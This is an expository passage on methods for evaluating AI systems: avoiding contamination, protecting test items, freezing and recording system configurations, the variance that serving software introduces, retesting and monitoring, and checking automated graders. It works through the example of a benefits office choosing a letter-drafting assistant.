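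Another option is cross-validation. The office would divide the 500 letters into four groups of 125, tune on three groups, test on the fourth, and repeat until it had tested on every group. Every letter would then count towards the result. But the office would have to tune four times and might end up with four different prompts, so the average score would measure its tuning method rather than the prompt it finally adopts.

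Unlike most evaluators, the office also keeps receiving new letters that it could use as test items. It could tune on all 500 old letters and test on the next 375 to arrive. Caseworkers would have to work out the correct answers, and the decision might be delayed by a few weeks, but the test would use current payment rates and the questions claimants are asking now.

### When the developer has trained on the test

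Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the data a model was trained or tuned on. It usually happens before the evaluator is involved, in data the evaluator can't see. An evaluator could split a public benchmark perfectly into development and test sets and still get an inflated score because the developer had trained the model on all of it. A private test that no developer has seen will also give inflated scores if the evaluator tries 20 prompts on it and reports the best result.

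Test items can enter training data without anyone intending to cheat. Developers collect text from much of the web, where people post benchmark files, worked solutions and teaching materials that reuse the questions. Exercises written for the later stages of training may also resemble benchmark items. The office's letters were never online, so exact copies are unlikely to be in the model's training data. The office should still check whether anyone gave the supplier any of the letters for a demonstration.

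### How much contamination researchers have found

Evaluators can look for contamination by searching the web for the test questions. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, took 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, nine from each of its 57 subjects. They counted a question as contaminated if a search turned up more than 30% of its eight-word sequences together with the correct answer, and 13.8% of the questions met that criterion. The rate for philosophy was 66.7%, but that was only six of nine questions. Finding a question online doesn't prove that any particular developer trained on it.

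They then reworded 100 other questions to describe people and things indirectly instead of naming them. The average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. A model that had memorised the original wording would do worse on the new versions, but so might one that hadn't, because an indirect description can make a question harder. Results also varied widely between models. GPT-4o, which wrote the new versions, did slightly better on them than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29.2% of the original questions right, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a fault in how the test ran or how a program read the answers.

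In a third experiment, Reddy M and Karmakar hid part of each question and asked the models to restore it. This test flagged 72.5% of the questions, over five times the share flagged by the web search. However, it counted a question if the model supplied one missing word, which a good reader can often do from context. The models also reproduced a hidden wrong answer word for word 14.2% of the time on average, which is harder to explain without memorisation. Reddy M and Karmakar's estimate that contamination added about four points to accuracy is weaker evidence, because it comes from a formula with a fixed multiplier and not from comparing scores.

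Researchers can get closer to the cause when a developer publishes its training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for semantic duplicates, which are training examples that pose the same problem as a test item in different words, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. A program picked out the training texts closest in meaning to each test item, and a language model then judged whether they were duplicates. The researchers checked its judgements against their own on 190 examples.

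They searched all the data from the later stages of training but only 1% of the much larger first-stage data. Even so, they found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises. No standard filtering method removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates on its own. The data also contained exact copies of about half of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since corrected that error.

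Spiesberger and colleagues also measured how such duplicates affect scores. They divided 250 items from MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, into two halves. They trained three small models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then trained fresh copies with 500 of those examples replaced by rewritten versions of items from one half. On the other half, the contaminated models scored 10 to 11 points higher than the uncontaminated ones. Part of the gap for Olmo arose because the uncontaminated model got worse during training.

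Splitting a public benchmark can leave test items that are easier because the model was trained on similar ones, even if the test items themselves are absent from the training data. The size of the effect varies. Training on rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one way of rewriting them lowered the score. The three models tested were also much smaller than the leading ones, whose training data outsiders can't search.

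*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) reports experiments that don't require the training data. Researchers deleted, rewrote or added noise to the information in a problem. A model that needs that information should do worse. Some models did better, which the paper attributes to leftover cues that triggered memories of the original. These gains appeared in many models but to very different degrees, so two models with the same score may not deserve the same trust. The inference is indirect, since rewriting can also make a badly worded question clearer.

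Contamination probably affects easy items most. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are more likely to appear word for word in training data, whereas hard ones are written by specialists under more control and circulate in fewer copies. Consistent with this, the search of Olmo's data found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates. The hardest items on an old public benchmark may therefore be the most informative.

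No current method can certify that a test is free of contamination. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies which concluded that no detection method is consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access to the model and stages of training. A high score on public test items may still be genuine, but evaluators can rarely rule out contamination.

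### Whether practice on similar problems should count as cheating

Memorising the answer to a test question is clearly different from having the skill. Semantic duplicates are harder to judge. One MBPP exercise asks for a program that flattens a nested list, which many programming courses teach. A large collection of code probably contains something similar, and a person who had practised that exercise would not have cheated.

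Some of the evidence supports this more relaxed view. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo on rewritten MBPP exercises, its score on HumanEval, a different programming test, rose from 55.3% to 67.0%. The model had apparently learned something about programming in general. Training on rewritten MuSR items didn't improve its score on a separate set of detective stories, but Olmo did little better than guessing on those stories with or without the training, so they were a poor test of whether the training had helped more generally.

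How much it matters that a model has practised on material similar to the test depends on the claim. For the office, practice on thousands of benefits letters would be an advantage, provided that next month's letters were similar. But the same score would be weak evidence that the model can reason about unfamiliar rules. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest also reporting results on a related benchmark where the model scores well above chance. If a developer's new model improves on the main test but not on the related one, it has probably learned the test's style more than the wider skill.

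### Four ways to protect test items

The International Network advises keeping the questions, the answers or both private to reduce the risk of contamination. Keeping only the answers private is weaker protection, because anyone who can solve the questions can post new answers. Private questions can also leak during testing, because a developer could in principle keep any that an evaluator sends to a model on the developer's computers. The office's contract should therefore bar the supplier from storing the test letters or training on them. The office would probably want this anyway, because the letters contain personal information.

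A model can't have trained on a question written after its training ended. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend benchmarks that their makers continually refresh, or that draw items at random from a growing pool. New items may still resemble old ones, so they protect better against memorised answers than against practice on similar problems. They also complicate comparisons over time. If the assistant scores 92% in March and 89% in June, the June letters may have been harder. The office could check by running the March version of the assistant on the June letters too.

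A canary string is a long random code that a benchmark's makers put in its files. Developers can filter out any document that contains the code. Outsiders can give a model the first part of the code and see whether it produces the rest, which would be almost impossible by chance. Adding the code takes little effort, but developers have to apply the filter, and it misses copies of the questions reposted without the code. A model that doesn't complete the code may therefore still have been trained on the questions.

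**Restricted access.** Evaluators can also control where the model is tested. Normally one side has to take a risk, because either the developer hands over its model, which may be worth billions, or the evaluator sends its questions to the developer. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot that avoids this choice. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes testing the model in a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that lets each side verify that its own material stays private. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, another outside evaluator, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased questions. They couldn't see the model's parameters, and Google couldn't see the questions or the responses.

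The pilot used a small model, and it ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators had to trust the technical safeguards there. A developer that can't see the responses can't learn from the failures or point out grading errors. The enclave keeps questions from leaking during the test, but it can't remove similar questions that were already in the training data.

### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

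In NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), data providers give NIST an original dataset that nobody else can obtain, along with a task to perform on it. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the models on the data without showing it to the developers. According to the road map NIST (2026) published in July, the data providers receive measurements of leading models on their own task, and the developers learn how their models compare with others under the same conditions.

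The programme is still small. It launched with three tests and results from a single model. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the tests, all of which involve images:

| Subject | Purpose of the test | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | A basic skill for controlling tiny semiconductor devices | 641 |
| Human genome | A basic skill for checking genetic variants | 10,000 |
| Public safety | Recognising emergencies in images | 3,000 |

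NIST scheduled the evaluation period to begin in August 2026. It plans to expand the evaluation in four phases and eventually wants hundreds of tasks, datasets and subject areas, but for now it will accept very few. A leaderboard will name each model and give its scores with measures of uncertainty. NIST posts results for all submitted systems, so developers can choose not to enter but can't hide a bad score once they have taken the test.

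NIST warns in its *FAQs* that performance on these tests should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks. Keeping the test data secret prevents contamination, but even an uncontaminated test on images from emergencies doesn't measure how well a system would handle the benefits office's letters.

Keeping the test items secret does not fully prevent tuning either. A developer that could submit 20 versions of a model and see each score could keep the best one without seeing any items. This would matter little on the 10,000 genome trials, because if each version were 90% accurate, the best of the 20 would score only about half a percentage point above that, even if their errors were independent. It would matter more on a small test, where NIST could limit the number of submissions or round the published scores.

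### Private tests and public tests

The main weakness of a private test is that outsiders have to trust whoever runs it. They can't check whether the questions are clear, the answers are right, or the test covers what its name suggests. Problems with all three are common even in published work, but when the items are public, anyone can find a wrong answer and report it.

Public items also let people repeat a result. Epoch AI could challenge Anthropic's score on GPQA-Diamond because both had the questions. The Network recommends comparing results with published scores because a large difference may mean that the evaluator is running a faulty copy of the model. An evaluator with only private items would have no published scores to compare with.

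Publishing training data also helps. Outsiders found the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo's training data only because its developers had published it, and the mistake was then easy to correct. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against concluding that Olmo is unusually contaminated, which would punish its developers for being open. Developers who don't publish their training data may have the same problem without outsiders being able to find it.

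For a decision about one system, I think the case for private test items is stronger, because an inflated score can lead directly to the wrong choice. For research that others will build on, the ability to inspect and repeat the work matters more. Many evaluators can get some of the benefits of both privacy and openness by publishing a few sample items and the full grading rules, letting an independent reviewer read the rest, and releasing the whole test when they retire it. Tests of dangerous abilities are an exception, since their questions may need to stay private permanently.

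The office can't publish claimants' letters, but it can let the city's auditor read all 125 and check the answers. It can also show the supplier the failed drafts from the tuning set without revealing the final test. If the assistant fails that test, the supplier may reasonably ask to see the drafts that lost it the contract. The office can then share them with the names removed, as long as it uses different letters in the next test.

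## Defining and freezing the system under test

Keeping the final letters private helps only if the office tests the same assistant its caseworkers will use. Suppose the office runs its test in February and adopts the assistant in March. In between, the supplier moves the model to a cheaper host, shortens its instructions and adds a privacy filter. Nobody has tested this version, although the product has the same name and the office's report still gives 91.2%.

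An evaluation result describes one configuration of a model and its software, instructions, tools and data. Evaluators can freeze that configuration until they have made their decision. They can also record it, so that anyone who later gets a different score can look for the cause. Freezing gives more protection, but most evaluators use models over the internet, on computers that someone else controls, so a good record is often the most they can manage.

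### What the office would have to write down

| Part of the configuration | What the office records | How it could change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The dated version, not only the product name | The supplier attaches the old name to a newer model |
| Provider and serving software | Which company runs the model, and on what software if known | The supplier switches hosts |
| Numerical precision | For example, 16-bit or 8-bit | The host reduces it to save memory |
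| System prompt | The full text of the standing instructions | The supplier adds a line asking for shorter replies |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | Randomness, answer-length limit, reasoning effort | A default changes |
| Tools | The version of the payment calculator | The city updates the calculator |
| Retrieved data | A dated copy of the rulebook | New payment rates come in |
| Filters | The version, and whether each filter was on | The supplier tightens the privacy filter |
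| Evaluation code | The exact version of the test and grading programs | A colleague fixes a bug between two runs |

Numerical precision is the number of bits the computer uses for each model parameter. Lower precision makes a model cheaper to run and can make its answers worse. Reasoning effort controls how long a model works on a problem before it answers.

The rulebook may be the easiest item to forget, because people don't usually think of it as software. If the city uploads new payment rates halfway through the test, the assistant will draft some letters using the old rates and the rest using the new ones.

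The International Network asks evaluators to document whether a model's safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice. The office should leave its filters on, since real letters will pass through them. An institute that wants to know the most help a model could give a criminal may have good reason to turn them off.

### Australia's version rule and the International Network's records

Australia's *Evaluate* applies its testing requirements only to formal testing, the phase in which the system has a formal version and the agency decides whether to deploy it. Under such a rule, the benefits office could change its prompt ten times a day while tuning, but once it started formal testing on the 125 final letters, any change would produce a new version that needed its own test.

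An agency that buys a system may also have to install it and connect it to the agency's own environment before formal testing begins. The office would therefore give a single version number to the assistant and the office's own rulebook and settings, because the supplier's number covers only what the supplier built.

Third-party evaluators usually can't freeze the models they test, so the International Network's advice to them is mostly about record-keeping. The Network recommends giving the evaluation itself a version label, such as 1.0.0. The first number changes for significant design changes, the second for additions or adjustments, and the third for bug fixes. Evaluators should also record the commit hash, which identifies the exact state of the test program, along with any details they know about how the provider runs the model. Each log should state whether it comes from a debugging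 run, a development run or the final test.

Neither approach is enough alone. If the office gave the assistant a version number but kept no record of its grading program, it couldn't tell whether a lower score in June came from the assistant or the grader. Recording the model's name and provider doesn't prove that the provider ran the same thing both times. A version number can also miss changes in behaviour. *Evaluate* warns that a system that learns from use will change its behaviour with no formal update, and it recommends asking the supplier whether the system does this.

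### The same model at 78% and 62%

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, measured how much the serving software alone can matter. They ran five openly downloadable models on a reference implementation and on five popular inference engines, the programs that load a trained model and generate its answers. They kept the models' parameters, the prompts, the precision and the type of processor the same, and avoided deliberate randomness by always selecting the most probable next token.

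The largest gap was on the GSM8K word problems. A small reasoning model from DeepSeek solved 1,035 of the 1,319 problems (78.47%) on the reference implementation and 816 (61.87%) on an engine called Ollama.

Two hidden defaults explained most of the difference. Ollama added a start-of-text marker to prompts the researchers had already formatted, and removing it raised the score by 7.35 points. Ollama also penalised the model for repeating tokens, which is a poor setting for arithmetic because the working has to repeat the numbers in the question. Turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.67 points. The two gains add up to more than the gap, so they probably overlap.

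Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, also scored about ten points lower on the same problems when run with Ollama. The scores of the three Qwen3 models hardly changed, and those of Qwen3 30B stayed within 0.09 points across all the engines. An evaluator who finds that one model's scores are stable across engines can't assume the same of another model.

Smaller differences remained after Pape and colleagues aligned the defaults. Computers round off after each step of a calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. When two candidate words are almost tied, that difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice. Prefix caching, in which an engine reuses its earlier work on the beginning of a prompt, can have this effect. Switching it off in Ollama changed the DeepSeek model's score on GPQA-Diamond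 by 3.54 points, or seven of the 198 questions. No optimisation consistently raised or lowered scores, so evaluators can't correct for these effects with a fixed adjustment.

Overall scores can also understate how much has changed. On Ollama, the DeepSeek model gave different answers to more than 360 of the GSM8K problems, but it got only 219 fewer right. Its vulnerability to prompts designed to get around its safeguards also varied by 8.9 points between engines.

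These experiments covered models of 4 to 30 billion parameters that the researchers ran themselves, so the figures may not hold for the largest commercial models. Two later papers support the general finding. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026), scores for the same model on the same benchmark had a standard deviation of about 2.7 points across engines, rising to 4.4 points when each engine used its default settings. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studies caching and finds that agents took a different path in most episodes under several configurations. A different path can still end in the right answer, so this doesn't mean most scores changed. But some of the run-to-run variation that researchers attribute to a model may come from the software that serves it.

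Readers can rarely check any of this in published work. Pape and colleagues found 2,257 conference papers whose authors had run a language model themselves and released no code. Only 36% of these papers named the software.

### What a host can change

An evaluator who rents access to a model has even less control. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers and concluded that the provider was the largest source of variation in scores. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with the best of 15 providers and below 40% with the worst.

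Much of that spread came from how providers served the model rather than how well it reasoned. Some providers refused requests when too many arrived at once, and Epoch AI counted these errors as wrong answers after three retries, though it doesn't do this for its regular published scores. Other providers returned empty replies or cut answers off below the length they advertised. One ran gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, at the same reasoning effort whichever of three levels the evaluators requested, because the setting didn't reach the model. These problems affected newer models more than established ones, which is awkward because people most want to test a model in its first week.

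The office should count missing drafts separately from wrong ones. A caseworker who gets no draft loses a few minutes and writes the letter as before, but may send a plausible draft that has the wrong amount.

The way an evaluator connects to a model can matter as much as the host. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported that scores on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one most evaluators use.

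Some changes to a system can't be detected from outside. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a public French government site where people compare language models. It acknowledges that some hosts may run models at 8-bit precision or lower without disclosing it. With closed models, the site's operators can't verify whether an answer came from the model alone or whether the company also routed the request elsewhere, used a tool or edited the output.

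### Faults that a developer's own tests missed

Developers can lose track of their own systems. In August 2025 Anthropic began sending some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer documents, which made the answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that the fault affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change to how the company shared work between servers then increased the rate, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The rate depended on the host, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

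An evaluator using Google's service that week would have tested an almost unaffected model, while an evaluator using Anthropic's own service could have tested a noticeably worse model under the same name. The second evaluator might not have noticed the fault from the score. If it had reduced accuracy from 90% to 70% on 16% of the benefits letters, the overall score would have fallen by about three points, which is well within chance variation on 125 letters. Anthropic's own evaluations didn't detect the problem either, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

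A second episode left the model alone and changed the product around it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces complaints about its programming tool to three changes made that spring:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort to make the tool faster.
- On 26 March it released an update with a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning during some sessions.
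- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies. Later tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

None of these changes affected customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API. Someone testing the models that way in March and April would have found nothing wrong, although people using the tool had good reason to complain. Weeks of internal testing before the April change had shown no drop because the company had run a narrower set of evaluations.

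The International Network recommends comparing results on the small exploratory set with published scores. This should expose gross faults, but it's a weak check when the set has only five items. An assistant whose accuracy had fallen from 90% to 75% would still get at least four out of five right 63% of the time. Pape and colleagues recommend recording the date and any identifying code the provider returns with its answers, repeating important evaluations, and describing the results as time-dependent. If the evaluator uses a service that passes requests on to several hosts, the evaluator should record which host answered each one. The office could also require the supplier by contract to give notice before changing the model, the host or the prompt.

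### Why a model's score doesn't carry over to the assistant

Suppose the supplier's model drafts a correct reply to 96% of letters when given the right page of the rulebook. In the finished assistant, a search program has to find that page and succeeds 95% of the time. A privacy filter then wrongly deletes text from 2% of good drafts. If these failures are independent and each one spoils the draft, the assistant drafts a correct reply to 0.96 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 89%, of letters. This is below the office's 90% target, even though the model alone exceeds it.

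Testing the model alone can also make the assistant seem much worse than it is. Without the rulebook, the model might quote last year's payment rates in half its drafts, while the assistant looks up the current ones.

Singapore AISI sets out a method, adapted from Singapore's Starter Kit, for testing whole systems. Evaluators first identify risks by asking what the system can do, how each feature could fail, which failures the safeguards don't cover, and what would happen if the safeguards failed. The benefits assistant can read claimants' files, so it could put one person's medical details in another person's letter. Testing the model without access to those files would not reveal this risk.

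Evaluators should next set up a realistic test environment. They should use the system as its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory of earlier conversations, but keep the test separate from live services. The office could copy its case database, fill the copy with invented claimants and disconnect the printer so that no test letter reaches a real person.

The test data should also be realistic. Singapore AISI wants test items that reflect the system's purpose, cover all the relevant topics and kinds of failure, and resemble the way people write. For the office, this means including letters that never ask a clear question, letters that raise three problems at once, and a few from people trying to trick the assistant. The office can't take the last kind from last year's post, because nobody was trying to trick an AI system then.

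Evaluators measure both the outcome and the process. Outcome measures for the assistant include the share of drafts that are correct and the share that leak personal data. Process measures include whether it opened the right page of the rulebook and whether it checked the files it claims to have checked. Process measures matter because a draft can be right by luck. If the assistant skips the rulebook and guesses a rate that happens not to have changed this year, the outcome measure counts the draft as correct, even though the same guess will be wrong once the rate changes.

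The right process measure depends on how much freedom the system has. If the assistant must always read the letter, look up the rule and calculate the payment in that order, the office can check for that sequence. An agent that plans its own work may reach the right result through different steps, so Singapore AISI prefers to check milestones, such as whether the agent updated the claimant's file correctly. When a system does badly, testing its parts separately shows where to fix it. In the example above, better searching could raise accuracy by up to five points, while a perfect model would add fewer than four.

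This work is expensive, and the results are hard to compare. Singapore AISI lists comparability as an open problem because system tests depend so heavily on their context. Another city with its own rulebook and filters would learn little from the office's 91.2% result, though it could reuse the method.

### Websites, memory and tools that won't stay still

Agents are harder to freeze because their success depends partly on things outside them. For example, the supplier might add an agent that looks up rents on housing websites, remembers earlier cases and books appointments. The International Network refers readers to several sources of advice on testing agents, including *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which contains a checklist for agent tests.

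Websites change without notice. OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer, uses live websites for some of its tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome browser section had stopped working because the sites' layout, addresses or functions had changed. This lowered one leading agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points. Comparing that score with one from the benchmark's first month would have made the newer agent look worse than it was.

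The checklist advises evaluators to freeze the whole environment when they release a benchmark and to avoid websites that keep changing. A saved copy of a housing site will always show the same rents, but it will become less like the real site over time, and an agent that handles the copy perfectly may fail when the real site adds a pop-up. Freezing makes results comparable but somewhat reduces their external validity, so it is better suited to comparing two agents than to making a final decision to deploy one.

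Zhu and colleagues tell evaluators to clear all leftover data before each new task, since one task could otherwise affect the next or even reveal its answer. But Singapore AISI wants the test to include whatever memory the real system has. The office can satisfy both by saving the agent's memory after, say, 200 ordinary cases and loading that same copy before every test letter.

Testing one copy of an agent covers only one possible history of use. An agent that has spent a year with a caseworker who always rounds down may not behave like the copy that the office tested. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), which summarises an October 2025 workshop of more than 40 specialists, notes that agents that adapt to individual users can come to behave quite differently, and that an agent's errors can compound over long tasks. Methods for testing this over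 days or weeks remain largely unexplored.

For **tools**, the checklist tells evaluators to specify the version of each one, plan for limits on how often an agent may call an outside service, and stop the test if that service fails. Even large companies have difficulty keeping a complicated environment running. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure problems. If the missing 23 were harder than average, the published scores were slightly too high.

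### How soon a frozen test expires

Many systems change too often for the testing described so far to be worthwhile. If the supplier updates its assistant every month and the office needs three weeks to grade the drafts, the result will apply to the current version for only about a week. A supplier could fairly object that freezing the system delays improvements. If Anthropic had kept its programming tool fixed during a three-month evaluation, its customers would have had the memory bug for longer.

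*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, March 2026) says that tests before release mostly take place in controlled conditions, which can't reproduce the variety of real use. Even a system that never changed could do worse over time as the letters it received changed.

The frozen test is still useful. The office needs some evidence before it uses the assistant on real claims, and without a fixed starting point it couldn't tell whether a later version was better or worse. But a single test can't justify using the assistant indefinitely. People who work on evaluation have three main replies to this objection, which the office could combine.

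**Retest triggers.** An evaluator can decide in advance which events require a new test. Singapore AISI suggests using the first evaluation to build a regression set, a group of items that the evaluator runs again after each change to see whether anything has got worse, and to decide how often to reassess the system. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to its programming tool's system prompt. The benefits office might adopt triggers like these:

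| Event | What the office does |
|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model | Repeats the full test with new letters |
| The supplier changes the prompt, a filter or a tool | Runs the regression set |
| The city changes its payment rates | Tests letters whose correct answers have changed |
| The supplier changes hosts | Sends 100 old letters again and compares the drafts |
| Nothing, as far as anyone knows | Checks a random sample of drafts each month |

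Comparing drafts directly is useful after a change of host because individual answers can change much more than the total score. If the stated payment differs in 15 of 100 letters, something has changed, even if the number of correct drafts is the same. The regression set can consist of letters the office has already used for tuning. Like any reused test, it will give too high a score, but it can still show a drop from one version to the next.

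**Monitoring after release** helps detect unannounced changes. Rao and colleagues used three workshops and 87 papers to sort monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service is dependable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it follows the rules, and what wider effects it has. For the office, monitoring whether the system works might mean checking the accuracy of drafts, and monitoring how people interact with it might mean checking whether caseworkers still read the drafts.

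The main practical barrier is that nobody establishes the right answer, or label, for every letter in daily use, as caseworkers did for the test. Rao and colleagues cite research that such labels are often late, costly or unavailable. The office could count how often caseworkers edit a draft, but fewer edits could mean either that the drafts are improving or that staff have stopped reading them.

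A better method would be for a senior caseworker to grade 50 random drafts a month and investigate if 10 or more are wrong. If the assistant were 90% accurate, this would cause a false alarm about one month in 40. If accuracy fell to 80%, the check would miss the drop in about 44% of months. It would probably detect the drop within three months, but by then many claimants would have received a wrong letter.

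User reports can reveal problems sooner. In both of Anthropic's episodes, users noticed the problems before the company's evaluations detected them, though the company at first found these complaints hard to distinguish from the usual ones. It is harder for the benefits office to rely on such reports, because a claimant who receives a wrong but polite refusal may never learn of the mistake.

**Change plans approved in advance** come from medical device regulation. Since December 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its device. Under the Food and Drug Administration's final guidance of December 2024 for devices that use AI, the plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application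 if it follows the agreed method. For example, the maker of software that reads X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner and release the update only if it misses no more fractures than before.

The office could put something similar in its contract. The supplier could update the rulebook and correct the wording of standard paragraphs without asking, as long as the assistant still passed the regression set, but would need permission to change the model. The office would then not have to repeat the full test for every small improvement.

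The approach depends on someone being able to foresee and control the changes. A device manufacturer usually decides when its software changes, but the assistant's supplier may rent its model from a developer that has no dealings with the benefits office and will retire the model on its own schedule. The Food and Drug Administration can also act against a manufacturer that departs from its plan, whereas the office can only enforce a contract, and must first discover the breach.

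### How large a change voids a result

None of these replies establishes when an old result is no longer valid. The experts in Rao and colleagues' workshops asked for thresholds that would trigger a review. The report lists how often to re-evaluate and what should prompt it as open questions, but doesn't propose answers because its purpose was to collect such questions.

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect on the score. Adding a single extra marker at the start of the prompt lowered one model's score on the GSM8K problems by more than seven points, while moving a different model between six pieces of serving software barely changed its score on the same problems. Version labels applied to the system have the same weakness, because a supplier may honestly call something a bug fix when the change to the code was small.

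The size of the effect would be a better criterion, but the office can learn it only by testing, and small effects take many letters to detect. Suppose a new prompt reduces accuracy by three points, and on one letter in ten, one version is right and the other is wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, the office would have to run both versions on roughly 870 letters, far more than it has. The office can't honestly promise to retest after every change that matters, because it wouldn't recognise some of them.

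An undetected change also matters more when the assistant originally passed by a small margin. An assistant that scored 98% could lose three points and still be comfortably above the office's target, but one that scored 91.2% could not. The office therefore has reason to set stricter triggers after a narrow pass.

Small changes can also add up. If the supplier makes ten updates and each lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, accuracy will fall from 91% to 86%, but no single comparison is likely to show a problem. The office should therefore compare each new version with the one it originally tested, as well as with the previous one. The supplier may have deleted the original version by then, so the office should keep all the drafts from the first test.

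## Scoring answers, checking transcripts and estimating error

The office can freeze only one version of the assistant, and the score will partly reflect capability elicitation, meaning the work staff put into its prompts, settings and tools. The office then has to mark the drafts and estimate how much mistakes and chance could have changed the result.

### One prompt for every model, or the best prompt for each

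Suppose the office is choosing between assistants A and B. With one standard prompt, A gets 90% of the tuning letters right and B gets 84%. After staff spend a day adjusting the prompt for each assistant, A gets 91% and B gets 93%. If these differences aren't due to chance, adjusting the prompts reverses the ranking.

The office should use the comparison that matches what it will do after buying. If someone will maintain the prompt, the tuned scores better reflect what claimants will receive, so B is the better choice. If the city makes every department use the same standard prompt, A is better, because B's advantage depends on tuning.

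Under the International Network's guidance, evaluators should always judge every model's answers with the same criteria and the same grader. Whether they also hold prompts and settings constant depends on what they want to learn.

Comparing assistants on their best prompts is fair only if similar work goes into finding each one's prompt. If B's supplier sends an engineer to help, and staff try 20 prompts on B but two on A, part of B's lead may come from that extra work. The office could allow the same number of hours and attempts for each assistant, and test the prompts on letters that are not in the final test. The Network also asks evaluators to record the settings they tried and rejected, so that readers can judge whether the test was fair.

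The Network applies elicitation to typical performance as well as the highest possible score. When measuring typical performance, the evaluator wants the test to match how the model would behave in practice. If caseworkers will use the assistant's default reasoning effort to save money, testing it at the maximum would overstate how well it will do.

### How much elicitation is enough

The office only needs to test the prompts, tools and spending it is prepared to adopt in ordinary use, but an institute that wants to know the most a model could do has no such limit. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of hacking agents in which performance rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget grew tenfold. It also reports that supplying a missing tool frequently improves performance by more than 10%.

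Allowing several attempts at each task can also raise a score. If a model has a 70% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 17% chance of succeeding all five times. An evaluator could honestly report any of these percentages, so readers need to know which one they are looking at.

*The Capability Frontier* (2026) argues that single runs of single models greatly understate what language models can do together. It covers 21 models and 16 benchmarks. At the same cost as each benchmark's best model, choosing the most suitable model for each question cut errors by 54%. When the choice also included several runs, errors fell by 82%. The paper corrects for the luck in picking the best of several noisy results, but it assumes a judge that always picks the best answer.

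The benefits office has no such judge, and it would have little need for the assistant if it already knew which draft was right. Someone breaking into a computer often has such a judge, because the attack either works or fails. The 82% figure is therefore more relevant to assessing hacking than to assessing the office's letters.

The amount of elicitation an evaluator needs also depends on the claim. One genuine success shows that a model can do a task, whereas a failure may only show that the evaluator chose a bad prompt. A claim that a model can't do something therefore requires much more elicitation. There is no agreement on how much is enough, so the safest wording is that the model failed with a stated budget and set of tools.

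### Checking an automated grader against caseworkers

Caseworkers can mark 125 drafts by hand, but the office would need an automated grader for thousands. The Network advises evaluators to validate such graders against human judgements on a representative sample.

A high overall agreement rate can hide a grader's tendency to accept wrong drafts. Suppose the assistant's true accuracy is 88%, and the grader accepts 99% of correct drafts but also 40% of wrong ones because they read well. The grader would agree with caseworkers on 94% of drafts, but its scores would put the assistant's accuracy at about 92%, above the 90% target. The office should measure separately how often the grader rejects good drafts and how often it accepts bad ones. A random sample of 100 drafts would contain only about 12 wrong ones, so caseworkers may need to add more wrong drafts from earlier, worse prompts.

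The Network also suggests prediction-powered inference, a method that uses a small number of human marks to correct a large number of automated ones. The office might run the assistant on 2,000 recent letters, have the grader mark every draft, and have caseworkers mark a random 200. If the grader's acceptance rate on those 200 is four percentage points higher than the caseworkers', the office subtracts four points from its rate on all 2,000. With the grader in this example, the corrected rate would have a standard error of about 1.8 points, compared with 2.3 for the caseworkers' 200 marks alone. A more accurate grader would reduce the standard error further.

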